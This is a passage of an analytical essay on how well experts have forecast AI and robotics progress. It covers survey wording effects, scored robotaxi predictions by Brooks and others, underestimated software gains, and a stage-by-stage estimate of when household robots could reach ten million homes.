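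However, survey dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some AI researchers how likely machines were to outperform humans at every task by certain years, and asked others in which year the chance would reach certain levels. The questions are logically equivalent, but the first group's answers implied even odds in 34 years and the second group's in 17. Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even larger difference. The researchers gave even odds of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but of machines being able to do every occupation by 2116. Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap, but they mention the possibility that the word "occupation" makes people think of physical work.

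Changing the wording of a question can double the forecast time, so a forecast that is off by about a factor of two is weak evidence. In 2016, researchers expected machines to fold laundry in 5.6 years, and it has taken at least ten and a half, which wording could explain. They also expected machines to produce publishable theorems in 43 years, but it took about ten, and wording is a less likely explanation for that error.

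Surveys may also over-represent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field. If so, the results for mathematics are even more surprising, because a group that leaned optimistic still predicted progress decades later than it came.

The surveys also covered only when AI would be able to do a task, not when anyone would be able to buy a robot that does it. In the 2023 survey, a task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could choose to build a system for it and finish in less than a year. By that standard the laundry milestone may be closer than it looks, because Physical Intelligence's π0.7 already folds clothes reliably in tests, although nobody has shown it folding as fast as a shop employee.

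### Two people who expected delay

At a Wired magazine event in London in 2013, someone asked Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who advised Google's car project in its early years, when robotaxis would reach the city. He jokingly answered 22 June 2026, but the year came from his real estimates at the time. As the date approached, he noted in *On Making an impossibly accurate prediction on robocars* that three companies were waiting for regulators' permission to start. "Impossibly accurate" is a little generous, since they had not yet begun carrying passengers, but missing by even a year or so over 13 years would be a very good result.

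Templeton believed in the technology but expected it to take far longer than Brin had predicted a year earlier. One good forecast proves little about his method, though, and the forecasts we hear about are a selected sample because people retell the ones that worked.

Brooks has a much longer record, having published dozens of dated forecasts on 1 January 2018 and scored them every year since. In January 2026 he judged that they had held up well and that, if anything, he had been a little too optimistic.

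Brooks's verdict depends heavily on one entry. He forecast that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose any pickup and drop-off points, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in 2024. Brooks concedes that the service "looks and feels like this", eight years early, but he doesn't mark his forecast as wrong. He objects that remote staff help the cars, and that a Waymo is more restricted than a human driver in where it will stop.

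The complaint about stops is partly justified. Brooks took about two dozen Waymo rides in 2025 and says the car rarely left him right at his house. His objection to remote staff is weaker, because those staff don't drive the cars and he has since waived it for another forecast. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in the summer of 2026, he reviews his prediction that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He let services like Waymo's count, found that they would still fall short, and declared the forecast correct 18 months early. But he did not apply that rule to the 2032 entry. He argues that he can still claim accuracy there because companies had promised cars that drive themselves without human help, and Waymo has not delivered them. Applying the same rule to both forecasts would give him one probable success and one clear miss.

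Even Brooks's success is less secure than he thought. He assumed that Waymo would finish 2026 in ten cities and would then have to grow fivefold in a year to reach 50. But Waymo had already tripled from five cities to 15 by the end of October, and would need to slightly more than triple again in 2027. Brooks will probably still be right, because growth of that kind gets harder and some of the cities may not be among the 100 biggest.

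The form of his forecasts also makes his record look better than it should. In most of them, he predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so he can be wrong only if it happens sooner. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside every item would have a nearly perfect score without giving readers any useful information.

A harder test looks only at things that have since happened. Three of his forecasts about driverless taxis qualify:

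- He expected a limited service in a major city no earlier than 2021. Waymo opened to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, so he is right only if suburbs don't count.
- He expected services in ten major cities no earlier than 2025, and Waymo got there in 2026.
- He expected a free choice of stops no earlier than 2032, and it arrived, more or less, in 2024.

His more recent comments have sometimes been too pessimistic as well. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla's taxi with no steering wheel was "years away from any realistic deployment", but Tesla put it into service that September.

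Brooks still predicted how common driverless taxis would be far more accurately than Musk or Zimmer did. But his date for a useful service was about eight years too late, while the dates given by the companies that persisted were three to five years too early. His long experience in robotics helped him predict the technology's spread more than its abilities.

His forecasts about household robots are mostly still open. He expects a robot that can get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter, to be available as an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and as an affordable one no earlier than 2035. In 2026 he wrote that these dates were in danger because no laboratory had shown such a robot. Slow progress can't make a "no earlier than" forecast wrong, so he evidently also treats the dates as rough estimates of when the robots will arrive. The forecasts are more informative as estimates,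 and they could be wrong in either direction.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Todd's scoring covers the opposite mistake, expecting too little of AI. Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, joined a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel collects dated predictions from AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with the best records at predicting world events. All three groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts did so less than the superforecasters and the public.

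| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
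| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the first two tests were higher than most but still much too low. He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem like the Millennium problems by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the advances in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

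A few forecasters erred the other way. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over its own development within about two years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the people behind the scenario, found that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026. This unusually aggressive forecast about software was therefore too fast by about a third, a small error compared with the errors in forecasts about self-driving cars.

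Most forecasters were also right to expect little visible effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been any. They underestimated what AI could do and, to a lesser extent, how widely people would use it, but not how quickly it would replace workers.

All the measures in the table concern software, and they cover a period when software progress sped up. Todd says that he and others were unsure in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, so they guessed somewhere between the old trend and the new one. That was reasonable, but the same approach could easily lead them to overestimate progress next time if the trend slows.

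### Too fast on physical work, too slow on intellectual work?

These records suggest that forecasters expected physical work too early and intellectual work too late. In 2016 researchers expected laundry-folding robots 38 years before AI that could prove publishable theorems, but the theorems came first. Moravec's paradox predicts an error in this direction.

The survey's organisers also chose their milestones in advance, which partly addresses Narayanan's complaint that nobody has checked Moravec's paradox on a fair sample of tasks. But only three of the 32 milestones require a robot. Two of those are late, and the third, the running race, looks likely to be early. Without the famous forecasts about cars and humanoids, there would be very little evidence that people are too optimistic about physical work in general.

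If the pattern is real, it counts against general-factor forecasts more than the three famous misses do. AI's ability in mathematics arrived decades ahead of schedule. If physical skill depended mainly on the same general ability, robots should be ahead of schedule too, but they are behind. This comparison holds even if forecasters misjudged when general ability would arrive.

Supporters of the short-lag view can fairly reply that models able to do research mathematics are only months old. If physical skills trail such models by two or three years, a robot should be able to fold laundry as fast as a shop employee by about 2029. The evidence so far shows that physical skills do lag, but the lag could still be as short as three years.

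It may also be better to divide tasks by whether failed attempts can be discarded than by whether the work is physical or intellectual. A mathematician's program can fail a thousand times and still succeed if one attempt produces a valid proof, and a running robot needs only one good race. But a failure matters on any trip a driverless car makes and any scan a radiologist reads. This division explains why Hinton's forecast was too fast even though reading scans involves no robot, and why the researchers' forecast was probably too slow even though running is physical.

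On this account, the forecasts failed mainly because people treated a good demonstration as nearly the same as reliable service. The same mistake would affect forecasts about office work wherever errors are serious and hard to spot. The account would also help explain why AI's revenue grew so fast, since programmers and writers can benefit from an unreliable assistant as long as they can check its work.

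The two accounts imply different timelines for low-risk chores. If robot hands and training data are the main obstacle, a robot that sorts socks may take almost as long to arrive as one that lifts an elderly person out of bed. If reliability is the main obstacle, the sock-sorting robot should arrive years earlier, because its mistakes don't injure anyone.

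## How to forecast physical and safety-critical uses of AI

A forecast such as "robots will do the housework by 2030" puts one date on several events that may be years apart. A robot has to fold a shirt once, and then fold shirts reliably every day. Its maker then has to convince buyers and insurers that it is safe, and build it by the million. Different obstacles delay each event, so a forecaster can estimate each wait separately and add the estimates.

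### The four waits

| Stage | Ends when | What sets the pace | Help from a better general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First capability | The machine does the whole task unaided, at least under test conditions | Ideas, training data, sensors and hands | Large for planning, smaller for movement |
| Sufficient reliability | It fails rarely enough for daily service | How fast engineers find and fix rare failures | Moderate, because one improvement can fix many rare failures |
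| Accepted proof of safety | Regulators, insurers and customers let it work unsupervised | Miles or hours of use, and public trust | Small, because each new version makes the old evidence less relevant |
| Wide use | It reaches a scale named in advance | Factories, costs, local permits and demand | Small, until AI helps to build the machines |

The stages can overlap, so adding up the time each one takes can make the predicted date too late. Waymo, for example, sold driverless rides for years before it had driven enough miles to say much about serious injuries.

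Whether AI will replace workers needs a separate forecast, because it also depends on demand for the work, as in radiology. At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk suggested that Uber drivers could manage fleets of driverless cars and that builders could lead crews of Optimus robots, according to Cailian Press (2026). He might be wrong even if the cars and robots arrive on time. The question hardly arises for housework, since most people who do it are unpaid.

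### How long each stage took Waymo

Waymo took six years and nine months, from January 2009 to October 2015, to achieve its first driverless ride on public roads. It took another five years, until October 2020, to make its cars reliable enough for a public driverless service. In the six years since, it has gathered evidence of safety and expanded to 15 cities, but it still accounts for a tiny share of US driving.

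Growth in those six years was very uneven. The service stayed small for three and a half years. Weekly paid rides then doubled about every seven months, from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to Oh, in *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. Waymo can also launch in new cities much faster than it did in Phoenix. Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) reports that Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides there in a few months, but takes much longer where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis.

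A company can also lose permission it already had. Waymo reviews its software against published acceptance criteria before putting it on public roads, and its cars have an excellent safety record on surface streets. California still declared its freeway driving an "imminent hazard" in November 2026. The state cited the three cars that drove into a construction zone and another that tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Nobody was hurt. Days later, Waymo issued two safety recalls, one over how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and one over how they handle traffic that a person is directing by hand (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). A forecaster should therefore name the roads, weather and places that a proof of safety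 has to cover.

The time between Waymo's milestones is only a rough guide to how long other machines will take. Its engineers started before deep learning worked well and had to invent methods that later companies could copy. A household robot also has some advantages over a car, such as being able to stop whenever it is unsure without blocking a road.

### A household robot, stage by stage

The example here is a robot that does the laundry, washes up and tidies in a home it was not trained in, with no remote operator. "Wide use" here means 10 million homes, which is about the number of robot vacuum cleaners sold in half a year. The table gives a fast, a central and a slow estimate of each wait in years, starting in December 2026.

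| Stage | Fast | Central | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First capability | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Sufficient reliability | 1.1 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Accepted proof of safety | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Wide use | 3.5 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| Total | 6.1 | 11.4 | 21.7 |
| Date of wide use | Early 2033 | 2038 | 2048 |

The first row is a judgement. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 can do many individual chores, but it fails too often on unfamiliar ones to complete a day's housework.

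To estimate reliability, suppose the robot does 20 small jobs a day and its owner will tolerate rescuing it once a week, which allows one failure in 140 jobs. If it starts by failing at one job in ten, its failure rate must fall by a factor of 14, which means halving 3.8 times. The fast column assumes the rate halves every 3.6 months, which is how often METR finds that time horizons on software tasks double. The slow column assumes 20 months, METR's estimate for Tesla's driver assistance, and the central column assumes ten months. If one failure in 50 breaks something, a robot that met this standard would still break something about once a year.

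No law requires a permit for a robot that folds clothes, but insurers and shops may still want evidence that it is safe. If they want 95% confidence that the robots cause less than one serious injury per 1,000 robot-years of use, they would need about 3,000 robot-years without a serious injury, by the same calculation that RAND used for cars. That would take six months with 6,000 robots, or three years with 1,000.

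The last wait depends on manufacturing. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and projects a rate of about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. Household sales in the example start at that rate, then double every seven months in the fast column (as Waymo's rides did), every year in the central column and every two years in the slow column.

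The full range runs from 2033, if every stage is fast, to 2048, if every stage is slow. If each stage has a 10% chance of being faster than its fast figure and a 10% chance of being slower than its slow figure, and the stages are independent, the middle 80% of outcomes runs from about 2036 to 2044. The stages are not fully independent, since a better robot hand would help with both capability and reliability, so a sensible range is wider than 2036 to 2044 but narrower than 2033 to 2048.

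A wealthy household could buy such a robot much earlier, once it was proven safe. Under the same assumptions, that would happen in mid-2029 on the fast estimate, early 2033 on the central one and 2040 on the slow one. Forecasters who don't specify whether they mean the first sale or the ten-millionth home can therefore be several years off, even if they understand the technology perfectly.

### The case that the old lags will shrink

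The central column relies on rates of progress from a time when people did nearly all the work. General models such as GPT-6 Astra can now control robots and help engineers write simulators, sort recordings and look for the cause of a failure. If they halved the time needed to fix each failure, the wait for reliability in the central column would drop from 3.2 years to 1.6.

AI may also speed up its own improvement. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reduces the question to whether doubling the research effort on algorithms, with the same number of chips, at least doubles the algorithms' quality. If it does, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who then double the quality again, until some other limit stops them. Past data are inconclusive but leave a good chance that the answer is yes. METR found that Anthropic's models have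 been improving faster, which suggests that some acceleration has already begun.

Investment is also far larger now. GM spent just over $10 billion on Cruise in total. Tesla planned to invest more than $20 billion in 2026 alone, partly in six new factories, including one for its Optimus robot, according to MarketBeat (2026). A company with that budget can build a production line before its robot works well, so the time it takes to make the robot reliable can overlap with the time it takes to bring it into wide use.

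Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, take the argument furthest. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), they describe three steps that could follow once AI can do all mental work:

1. AI directs human workers, giving each of them expert instructions. This could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the human workers and build more robots and factories. The whole stock of machines could double about once a year.
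3. Very small machines copy themselves in weeks or days.

Humanoid production has recently doubled every six months, but it started from almost nothing and drew on existing suppliers. Davidson and Hadshar's slower figure of one doubling a year covers the suppliers too. They also expect doublings to speed up with experience, as costs in many industries fall each time total output doubles. An AI that learned ten times as much as people do from each robot it built could reach any given doubling speed with a tenth as many robots. It would get there 3.3 doublings sooner, or about three years at one doubling a year.

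History offers some support for very fast growth in production. Denain and Rivière found that US fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before mobilisation for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year after it began. The surge in drone production for the war in Ukraine began in small workshops rather than ordinary factories, and output passed two million drones a year.

### The case that factories, law and trust keep their own pace

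Denain and Rivière are more cautious about humanoids. Building a new factory takes six to nine months in China even with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting a car plant can take as little as six months. The scarcest parts are precision gearboxes called reducers, which let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Suppliers worldwide make about three million a year of one important type, and each humanoid needs six, so they could supply enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year even if they had no other customers.

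Denain and Rivière think that if demand jumped at the end of 2027, 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would clearly be achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible. The fast column in the household example reaches about 7 million a year after three years, which would already require nearly everything to go well.

They leave out robots that build robots, which are central to Davidson and Hadshar's argument. But Davidson and Hadshar also point out that this effect would become important only after many capable robots were already at work. If so, an industrial explosion would speed up production of the second 10 million household robots more than the first 10 million. AI that directs human workers could help sooner, because it doesn't need robots.

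Using more robots can shorten testing, since 6,000 robots can gather as much test data in six months as 1,000 gather in three years. But someone still has to build the robots and find 6,000 willing households, however capable the AI model is. According to Cailian Press, Musk said at the shareholder meeting that demonstrating a robot is fairly easy, but making one work reliably for a long time with no engineer looking after it is much harder. He added that a human hand repairs itself, while a robot's hand has to be both dexterous and durable.

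Brooks, the sceptical roboticist, expects that walking humanoids will have to stay away from people because of physics. A robot needs to put a lot of energy into its limbs to balance on two legs, and if it falls, that energy can hurt whoever is nearby. He argues in his essay on dexterity that a robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass, so the safety of a small robot is little evidence that an adult-sized one would be safe to stand beside. His objection is strong against walking robots but hardly applies to household robots on wheels, such as GigaAI's, which don't need to balance.

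Law adds delays that have little to do with how well the AI drives. US rules generally require a brake pedal, though a manufacturer can get an exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles. Tesla certified that its Cybercab complied without applying for an exemption, which led to a dispute with the federal regulator, according to trend.at's *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (2026). Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, adds that every country sets its own rules and that insurers and courts still have to decide who pays when a driverless car crashes.

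Even a supervised system can take longer to approve than expected. In January 2026, Musk said he expected Europe and China to approve Tesla's driver assistance in February (National Business Daily, 2026). In December he was still hoping for EU-wide and Chinese approval that month, although several EU countries had approved it individually. Regulators will presumably ask harder questions about a system that drives without supervision.

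Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the public will hold machines to a higher standard than people. He told Sataua that robotaxis have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers if companies want to expand. Like Koopman, he doubts that miles driven on old software prove much about new software. If he is right, faster improvement will shorten the wait for capable machines much more than the wait for public trust in them. Waymo's experience only partly supports him, because the company grew to hundreds of thousands of riders a week while arguments about its safety continued.

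In the household example, if AI research became so fast that first capability and sufficient reliability took no time, the central date for wide use would move from 2038 to early 2033. Moving it to mid-2031 would also require the fast estimate for manufacturing. The optimists are probably right that the early waits will shrink, and the results from Astra and the acceleration in software support this. They have much less evidence about the later waits, and the freeway ban shows that a company with an excellent model and plenty of money can still be sent back a stage.

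### Forecasts now open

Several forecasts about cars and robots have deadlines in the next few weeks or years. Most were stated without a precise enough threshold, so the table lists suggested tests.

| Forecast | Due | A fair test | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: more than a million paid US rides a week | End of 2026 | Waymo reports at least one such week | Over 500,000 |
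| Tesla: driverless service in "dozens" of US cities | End of 2026 | Public rides with no employee aboard in at least 24 cities | Eight metropolitan areas |
| Musk: unsupervised driving works "everywhere on Earth" | End of 2027 | 1,000 trips on routes that outsiders choose in 20 countries, with no intervention | Limited areas of two US states |
| Musk: a useful Optimus at scale | Around the fourth quarter of 2027 | 10,000 built in a quarter, with outside customers using them for unaided work | Production line starting up |
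| Brooks: robot hands still "pathetic" beside human ones | 1 January 2036 | No robot on general sale does ten everyday hand tasks in less than twice a person's time | Holding |
| Brooks: walking humanoids too unsafe to be near people without new mechanical designs | 1 January 2036 | No safety authority clears an adult-sized one of today's type to work among the public | Holding |

Waymo will almost certainly miss its target of a million rides a week by the end of 2026. The company said it was on a path to that target in *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025), and its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, repeated the forecast in February. The extrapolation was reasonable, since Waymo would have reached a million in about October if rides had kept doubling every seven months after March. Instead, the company has given roughly the same public figure for eight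 months.

That figure understates the service's growth. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Waymo's driverless miles rose from about 3.9 million a week in the second quarter to 6 million in late November. The cars may have driven many of the extra miles without passengers, as they did in California. FutureSearch expects Alphabet to report about 650,000 rides a week for the fourth quarter, and gives a 10% chance of more than 880,000. Even if that forecast is off by a third, the service would still have been growing quickly.

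Musk's forecast about driving is much harder to judge. He told shareholders on 3 December that he was 99% confident that Tesla's unsupervised system would work everywhere in 2027, but said that governments might still limit where people could use it. That exception is fair, because he can't control foreign regulators, but it also lets him blame them for nearly any delay. The test in the table therefore allows a person to sit at the wheel where the law requires one. If the system finished all 1,000 trips, we could be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about one trip in 330. That would be good evidence that it can drive worldwide, but far from proof that it is safe.

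A well-calibrated forecaster who is 99% sure is wrong once in 100 times, and Musk's record on self-driving cars is far worse. Tesla's cars are much better now than when he made his earlier promises, but expanding from parts of Texas and Florida to every road on Earth in 13 months would be faster than any previous expansion of self-driving cars. Musk was more careful when a shareholder asked about owning a Cybercab. Ehsan reports that Musk thought it would be dangerous to let everyone move stuck cars remotely, and the car has no steering wheel for an owner to use instead.

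"At scale" is also vague in the Optimus forecast. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) says the Fremont line may eventually make a million robots a year, but Musk did not promise that number for 2027. At six gearboxes per robot, a million robots would need twice the world's current output of the scarcest type of gearbox. Tesla says it is inventing new ways to make gears. 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026) reports that the first outside customers, around the end of 2027, would mainly use Optimus for dangerous or repetitive industrial work. Homes would follow as production grew, so Musk could meet this forecast without any robots doing housework.

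In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks also forecasts that Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, will decide whether self-driving cars succeed in the US over the same ten years. He writes that "No one else matters." The forecast would be wrong if another company ran the country's largest driverless service, and Tesla's growth in Texas already makes the forecast look risky. Brooks adds that profits will depend on how often people have to intervene, which outsiders can track in California's data on remote assistance.

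Several older forecasts are still open. 1X forecast its first NEO deliveries by the end of March 2027, Musk forecast Optimus orders by September 2027, and Hinton's revised forecast for radiology runs to 2031. Brooks forecast driverless taxis in 50 big US cities no earlier than 2028 and household robots no earlier than 2030.

### When AI will match human experts

Two recent forecasts of general AI progress have very different consequences for physical work. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He thinks automating AI research would then produce systems at least as good as the best experts "in every field" by 2030, plausibly in 2027.

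The phrase leaves open whether Patel means the knowledge in fields such as surgery and plumbing or the work itself. An AI could diagnose a leak better than any plumber but lack a robotic hand that could reach the pipe to fix it. His forecast could therefore come true for expertise years before it came true for jobs. A fair test would score the two separately, with experts judging the AI's written work to test expertise and robots doing the physical work to test job performance. Patel also grants, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), that current models lack basic abilities to learn and that this makes them less productive at work.

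Erdil, whose version of Moravec's paradox has held up well so far, expects a longer wait. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI's self-improvement will make it better than any human expert before 2029. His opponent in the debate, Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. That presumably includes physical work, since he co-founded Mechanize, which aims to automate all work. In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil said human-level AI was about three decades away, so he now expects it much sooner, unless he means something different by full automation.

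Erdil also expects that by the end of 2027, AI will control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. This will be easy to check. A good test would be to film a robot folding a basket of clothes it had never handled, without cuts or a remote operator, next to a shop employee with a similar basket. If the robot keeps up, the fast estimate for first capability will look about right, but if it still takes two minutes to fold a shirt, the slow estimate will look more likely. Neither result would help much in predicting when households will have a robot they can leave alone with the laundry.
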